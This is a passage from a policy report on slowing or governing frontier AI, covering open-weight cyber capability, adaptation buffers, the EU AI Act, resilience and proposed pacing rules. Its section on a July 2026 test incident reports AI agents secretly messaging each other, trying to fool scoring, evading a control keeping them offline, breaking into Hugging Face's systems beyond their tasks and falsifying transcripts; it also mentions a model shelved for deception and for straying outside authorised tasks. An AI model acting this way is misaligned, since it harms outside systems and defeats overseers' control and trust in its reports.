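The lag is somewhat longer for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks and had them attack simulated company networks from start to finish. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched four-month-old closed models on the short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on the networks. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that the models could break into a well-guarded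 company.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its successor, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months.

AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. Developers cannot monitor or ban people who run a model on their own machines, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. At list prices, a full attempt on one of the simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, compared with about $85 with the older closed models.

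The leading open-weight models still need expensive servers. However, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier.

### Non-proliferation and Toner's reply

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists through non-proliferation. They propose compute security (tracking advanced chips), information security (securing the weights of models that people could misuse) and AI safeguards (technical measures that make models less likely to help with an attack). Together, they cover the main ways a terrorist could get help from AI, which are running a model privately, obtaining someone else's, or misusing one that a company hosts.

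Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind this proposal. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that a single success might kill thousands or even millions. She also agrees that there are few other ways to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading. But she objects to that goal because she thinks pursuing it for more than a couple of years would be ineffective and invasive.

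To explain why, she imagines that advances in nuclear technology keep reducing the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. At first, governments could track large uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Nuclear technology has not developed like this, but AI has. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

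The record of the chip controls supports Toner's view. The United States has failed to stop smugglers from moving tens of thousands of chips, so it has little chance of finding eight in a basement. Toner does think chip controls can realistically limit who builds the huge clusters that frontier models need.

Toner's reply is weaker against people who want only a temporary delay. She notes that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, turn out to want something like a one- or two-year wait before new capabilities become openly available, and she supports limited delays herself. The remaining disagreement is over whether to plan for the end of the delay.

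### Adaptation buffers

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, software companies can build the best models into defensive tools, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from a large cyberattack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued for such work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reasoning that controlling which models exist and who has them gets harder as the number of developers grows.

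Delaying wide availability or recognising the danger earlier would lengthen the buffer. If testers can predict a capability six months before a frontier model has it, and open-weight models follow four months after that, defenders have ten months to prepare. Holding back open-weight equivalents for another three months would give them thirteen.

Three months may be enough to repair a widely used program, but it makes little difference to a vaccine that takes five years to develop, so early warning is especially important for biological threats. In early 2025, Toner thought that the buffer for models that can help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. But an early warning does not guarantee that anyone will use the time well. A few months later, the US government ordered its DNA screening rules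 to be revised or replaced.

A company that withholds its model does not delay rivals who are developing the same capability independently. It does delay rivals who learn by copying the model's answers, because they need access to the model. In either case, the company can give defenders the model before most attackers have it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

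In practice, the delay gave defenders only about six months, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. Researchers used the time to study whether readers found the model's articles credible and whether extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

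This is weak evidence that staged release works, because GPT-2 was probably not capable enough to do much damage. The detector did not solve the problem either, because later models wrote quite differently and much better. The case does show how a fixed capability gets cheaper. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model in a day for $672, about a 75th of the earlier cost. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.4 a year, slower than any of the estimates above, though neither project was aiming for the lowest possible cost.

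### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a more serious test. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would release the model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that day that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He thought the restriction was justified because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

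OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to customers on 23 April, 16 days later. GPT-5.5 scores 162 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, and Mythos Preview scores 165. Customers could use GPT-5.5 only through OpenAI, which could still watch for misuse. Open-weight models took longer, and the best of them scored 160 in October. Defenders therefore had only about two weeks before a rival company sold access to a similar model, but at least six months before anyone could download one as good as Mythos Preview.

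Anthropic and about 50 partners used the time mostly to find flaws. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would steadily shift its support towards these later steps.

Repairs have still been slow. In November the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported, of which 7,349 were public and only 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had listed nearly 12,000 new findings since September but just 15 more fixes. Fixes averaged 31 a month over the seven months, and at that pace 7,000 would take almost 19 years.

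The count may exaggerate the failure. A company can repair its own software without anyone updating Anthropic's list, and not every finding needs a repair. More than 1,600 were duplicates, Anthropic withdrew another 419, and the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck sells information about security flaws, so it is not a neutral observer. But in May Anthropic itself had identified repair as the bottleneck, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the same low number of fixes.

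The restricted release gave defenders a head start, but they seem to have spent much of it building up a backlog of unfixed flaws. Those flaws can still be exploited, and a list of thousands of them would be valuable to a thief. However, VulnCheck found that attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, so the delay in fixing flaws has not yet led to many known attacks.

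In the same week as VulnCheck's count, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Each new model can start another buffer before defenders have finished with the last one. To keep up, defenders would have to spend far more on people who can check reports and repair code, many of whom are volunteers.

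Even a finished fix protects only the computers whose owners install it, and it can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Some organisations, such as hospitals and power companies, can't easily take their systems offline and may need months to plan an update.

### Where preparation is not enough

Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. If AI advances very quickly, societies might face several new kinds of attack at once, along with economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about their chances in that case. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Or critical infrastructure might prove too hard to secure in time. The Glasswing backlog makes this last worry look more realistic than it did when she wrote.

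Her argument also leaves out the danger that AI systems escape human control. People have long experience of defending themselves against criminals and terrorists with new tools, but none with machines more capable than they are. An adaptation buffer relies on a new model being fairly safe while only its developer and a few partners have it. A model that might act against its developer is dangerous from the day the developer starts using it. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, makes a related criticism of rules that apply only when a company releases a model, because some of the most serious risks might come from models that companies use internally.

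Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from much the same facts about falling costs and concludes that governments should be able to stop developers from training such models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a few large data centres, which inspectors could find. The finished model takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive, and it runs on a few chips. Even if a developer deleted it, a rival country could not be sure that no copies remained.

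Toner's approach is more practical for misuse by criminals, because the dangers arrive gradually and people can repair much of the damage. Barnett's argument is stronger for a model that could cause a catastrophe before anyone had time to respond. But acting on it requires governments to identify such a model before anyone trains it, and to trust that their rivals will hold back too.

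## AI in society: rules on use and resilience

Even if governments can't stop dangerous AI capabilities from soon becoming cheap, they can still regulate how people use them and prepare society for the harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made one of the fullest cases for this strategy. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it may transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but will remain a tool that people can control.

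### Why adoption may set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products. Invention can be very fast, but adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

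Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first.

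If most of the harm comes with adoption, regulators have time to act. They already oversee many of the hospitals and banks adopting AI. Rules on use also face less competitive pressure than limits on development. A country that lets its hospitals use unsafe AI mainly harms its own patients, so its rivals have little reason to copy it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did. They leave out military AI, where the comparison would fail.

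But slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the capability. They point out that for years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than people at finding software flaws. These tools have mostly helped defenders, who could run them on their own systems first. AI may follow the same pattern, but the Glasswing backlog shows that finding flaws first helps only if someone has time to fix them.

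### The case against extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the later essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order banning open-weight models would do all three. Voluntary testing before release is much less extraordinary, and they accept that it could give defenders useful time. They also consider the chip export controls modest.

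Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, worry that the restrictions would keep growing. A government determined to keep a capability scarce might start by restricting open-weight models, then restrict access to models that companies host, and perhaps limit what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

They also think non-proliferation is brittle. One discovery that makes training much cheaper, or one theft of a model's weights, could defeat it, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. Limiting the number of developers would also leave more products dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

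Training models to refuse harmful requests has a different weakness, which is that the model often lacks the facts that determine whether a request is harmful. If someone asks for a persuasive email, the model cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, which means tricking people into revealing passwords or other information. An email filter can stop the phishing message whoever wrote it, so Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences at the point of attack.

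Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for frontier models comparable to enriched uranium, so Kapoor and Narayanan go too far when they say that AI has none. Their argument, like Toner's, is much stronger for a given level of capability than for the frontier.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan started a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani and set out its position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They fault AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics for assuming that a powerful enough AI would overcome every practical obstacle. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, slow clinical trials will limit the benefit, so they want to find out whether trials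 can safely become faster.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the "most neglected" defence against AI's risks and want to make it central. They would treat aligning AI with the intentions of its makers and users as only one of several defences. Like Toner, they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

### How the EU AI Act works

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by its use. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including giving people social scores and reading employees' emotions at work. The next tier, high-risk uses, includes grading exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan.

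*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) lists risk management, data governance and human oversight among the duties for high-risk systems. Companies must also register these systems in an EU database and monitor them after sale, according to the law firm Steptoe. The same language model could therefore be subject to strict rules when used to rank job applicants and almost none when used to suggest recipes.

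The Commission's original 2021 proposal classified AI almost entirely by use. That left a gap for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A company could train one and sell access to thousands of businesses without choosing a high-risk use itself, yet a flaw in the model could affect all their products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a separate chapter on these models.

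Under that chapter, makers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the economy or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below this fixed threshold. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains that the EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and corrections, and impose sanctions. So the best-known law on AI use also regulates some AI development.

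Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that an amending law took effect six days earlier. It postponed the high-risk duties and added the ninth ban. In December 2026 the position is:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans | Since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
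| Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026, with marking by some older systems since 2 December |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026; older models generally have until August 2027 |
| Duties on standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

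The bans and transparency rules therefore apply now, but most of the duties that would change how employers, schools and banks use AI do not. Enforcement may also be uneven at first. National authorities gained their powers in August, but Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only where governments have set up those authorities.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law, so companies wanted to see them before redesigning their products. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament reports that they had published only one by October 2026.

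The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time without fixing this. The EU delayed its rules on standalone systems by 16 months. If the price of a given AI capability keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, it will fall about thirtyfold in that time. By then some uses may be too common to change easily, as Collingridge warned.

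### A narrow law on intimate images

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, deals only with intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. It criminalises knowingly publishing such images, including realistic ones made with AI. Online platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They had until May 2026 to set up a request process, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that do not comply.

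An Ohio man reportedly became the first person convicted under the Act, in April 2026. The conviction shows that prosecutors can use the law when they can identify the offender, but it is little evidence of how quickly platforms remove images. Civil liberties groups warn that a platform facing a 48-hour deadline may delete lawful material without checking it properly.

The law does not go out of date when a better image generator appears, because it depends on what someone published rather than on the software they used. It resembles the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons in this respect. But a platform has no duty to remove an image until the victim asks, and by then other people may have copied it. The EU's new ban applies earlier. It covers selling, supplying and using the AI systems themselves, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, but it will be hard to enforce against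 someone who runs an open-weight image generator at home.

### Avoiding, resisting and repairing harm

Resilience covers measures that help whether or not a law deters anyone. Bernardi and colleagues supplied much of the framework for AI in 2024. They describe a chain of events in which a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Society can step in at each of the later stages, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects:

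| | Attack on a power grid | Election manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoid** | Better detection of intruders; agreements between countries to prosecute attackers | Laws against interference; checks that social media accounts belong to people |
| **Defend** | AI tools for defenders; networks for sharing warnings | Public awareness campaigns; tools that detect AI-generated content |
| **Remedy** | Backup systems, rapid repair and compensation | Open investigations and, in extreme cases, a new vote |

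The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, 20% succeed and each success costs $10 million, for a total of $200 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate or the cost of each success would reduce the total to $100 million, and halving all three would reduce it to $25 million. If nobody can repair the damage, as in a pandemic that kills millions, limiting the harm depends almost entirely on avoidance and defence.

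Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out as new risks appear.

Brian Jackson (2026) adds an argument from national self-interest in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. Jackson expects AI accidents to become routine because companies are adding unpredictable software to systems that are already complicated and closely connected. A country that limits the damage will keep more of AI's benefits. It can also protect itself from accidents that begin elsewhere, often without needing to know who or what caused them.

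In one of Jackson's illustrations, a country gets advanced AI later than its rival but has 5% lower costs from accidents and misuse. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and accidents and misuse cost the leader 98. The leader gains 2 a year and the more resilient country gains 6.9. If the resilient country starts five years late, it overtakes the leader about two years after starting. But if the leader's costs are only 50, catching up takes a century. Resilience is a large competitive advantage only if AI does a great deal of damage.

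A country can build resilience without its rivals' agreement and still benefit, even when the advantage is small. It does not face the stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma that makes slowing development so difficult. This is probably the best argument for building resilience. Companies within a country can still face a similar problem, because one that pays for good security may suffer anyway if its suppliers do not.

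So far, governments have planned for resilience more often than they have acted on it. Jackson notes that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 includes work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and responding to AI incidents. China's plans call for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the EU concentrates on safety rules. None of the three treats the ability to withstand AI accidents as a source of national advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American record "underwhelming", and say the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as legal protection for safety researchers. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies need the most help. Helping them requires money and cooperation from many bodies, which makes it harder to announce than a restriction on a few AI companies.

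### An attack that began in a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI along with a researcher from another safety group.

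The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. A fault in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began looking for ways to fool the automated scoring. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

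The scale of the attack is clearer than the motive. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

Rules on customers' use could not have prevented this, because there was no customer. OpenAI had no account to ban, and it had no harmful request to refuse because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. At least one of the models was for internal use only, so limits on who could buy it would have made no difference. The EU Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a product on the market. Its separate duties on the most advanced models begin earlier, but it is less clear how far they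 apply to a company's internal tests.

The attack also weakens a central part of the case for AI as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development. They expected companies to catch a badly behaved system in low-stakes tests, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions, but in this case the test itself caused the harm. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

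The resilience advocates' best reply is that good defences make a target safer whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argued before the attack that stronger infrastructure and cybersecurity would protect against misaligned AI as well as criminals. Hugging Face would have needed good defences against human hackers even if the development of new models had been slowed, since existing models can already help attackers.

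This is a good reason to invest in resilience, but it does not fully answer the problem. When an attack comes from a developer's unreleased model, there is no adaptation buffer, because the model has a head start and outsiders may not know it exists. The argument also weakens as models become more capable, because defences that stop current agents may not stop later ones.

Some AI company employees saw the attack as a wider warning and called for slower development, but governments could also regulate a developer's own use of its models, for example by requiring it to isolate risky tests and report serious failures. METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. Companies would also have to protect those records from the agents, since about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. An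 inspector with the power to stop an unsafe test would both govern use and restrain development.

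## Frontier AI companies: attempts to slow down, 2023 to 2026

Biologists paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974, when nobody was yet making money from it. AI developers have argued about a pause since 2023 while competing for customers and investors. Early appeals for a pause did little to slow them, but in the second half of 2026 some companies began to delay releases and training, though only by weeks or a few months.

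### Three public appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), companies could continue other AI research and keep existing products on the market. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that the first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies.

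No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched a competing AI company a few months later, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month pause might have had very little effect on the leading developer.

Anthropic instead promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to pause development if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of capability before it had adequate safeguards for that level. This was more sensible than a fixed six-month pause, but Anthropic wrote the policy and could change it, which it did in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, and that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down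 alone.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause. The 2023 letter had proposed a minimum length for the pause but no test of safety. The 2025 statement made the end of the ban depend on meeting its conditions, with no set date. It did not offer a way to tell which training runs might produce superintelligence, which a regulator would still need.

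In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing on when to use the tools.

According to Fortune (2026), some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed a letter on pacing, and the company had temporarily changed its own pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told the magazine that these were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

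### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without stopping training. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had.

Two developments had persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

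His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a frontier company with roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Without them, a company that slowed down could not be sure its rivals had done the same. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and has since begun working with evaluators.

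Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn how later models might misbehave would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the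 risk.

This fits the game-theory models at the start of this report, in which slowing down helped little unless someone used the time to make the technology safer. But studying AI models is only one way to use the time. In 2023 companies could have improved their security, and governments could have trained inspectors and written technical standards, without a more capable model to study. The EU's slow progress on standards for its AI Act shows how long such work can take. As in Collingridge's dilemma, waiting until models are dangerous enough to learn from also leaves less time to act on what is learned.

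### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could also block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if it judged the risk to the public unacceptable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

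Amodei also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. He wants to draw a line between two extremes. At one extreme, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data, which worries almost nobody. At the other, a model could build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor could build the next. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

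The waiting period restricts how a company uses a finished model, but its purpose is to slow development. How much it does so depends on how quickly each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose that the first new model takes 120 days of research, that each later one takes the same amount of work, and that every model doubles the speed of research once the company may use it. The models would then be ready on these days:

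| New model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 180 | 187 | 210 |
| Third | 210 | 224 | 270 |
| Fourth | 225 | 246 | 300 |

With a 60-day wait, researchers start on the second model at the old speed. They finish half the work in 60 days, then the other half in 30 days at double speed. By the fourth model, the accumulated delay is 21 days with a 14-day wait and 75 days with a 60-day wait.

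Without a wait, the gap between models would keep halving, and an unlimited number of models would arrive before day 240. This is impossible in practice because experiments take time and chips are limited, but it is a simple picture of the runaway progress people fear. A wait rules it out, because no model can contribute to research until some time after it is ready.

A company could try to avoid the rule by making many improvements, each too small to start a new waiting period. It might also use the new model for safety research that happens to improve capabilities. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice either of these than an inspector who visited once a year.

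### What Anthropic has done itself

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier". Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and interprets the difference as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

The company also postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says it wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a particular incident. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

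Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point, particularly as METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of work brings about as much progress as 12 weeks did then. Investors did not seem alarmed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, though other news may have helped.

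### How much time the delays would gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a long international slowdown, has modelled these measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delay to two milestones: an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate AI research, and an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

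| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Both waits delay the second milestone by more than the first, as expected if delays accumulate. The pretraining delay has a much smaller effect. It pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days in the model, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

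The assumptions favor the waiting periods. The longer one begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, so companies cannot avoid it by taking small steps. The shorter one stays in force while AI rapidly speeds up its own development, although Anthropic has promised it only as an experiment and it does not bind any rival. The results are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and there is no past case of AI automating its own development against which to test such a model.

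Even so, the estimates help compare the measures. A short wait that applies repeatedly could matter more than a longer delay to a single training run. The estimates also suggest that the waiting period alone would gain far less than the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. He does propose other measures, and a regulator could extend the wait or block a training run. But to gain a year, the government would probably have to use those powers often.

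A six-week delay may also be worth more than the model implies, because Anthropic could use the time to prevent the theft of its next AI system. That would be a benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

### What OpenAI and the US government did

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new model. OpenAI kept developing other models after withholding this one.

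President Trump rejected a slowdown. The day after Amodei's September essay, he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new term for AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that developers agreed to set up. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor. A committee of independent board members oversees the arrangement.

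The accord is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Several of the practices already existed at the companies that signed (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Those practices had not prevented the attack on Hugging Face, in which a model got around a control meant to keep it off the internet. The outside audits could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, but a company that ignores the audits faces no legal penalty under the accord.

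Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws. They differ in other respects:

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
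| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
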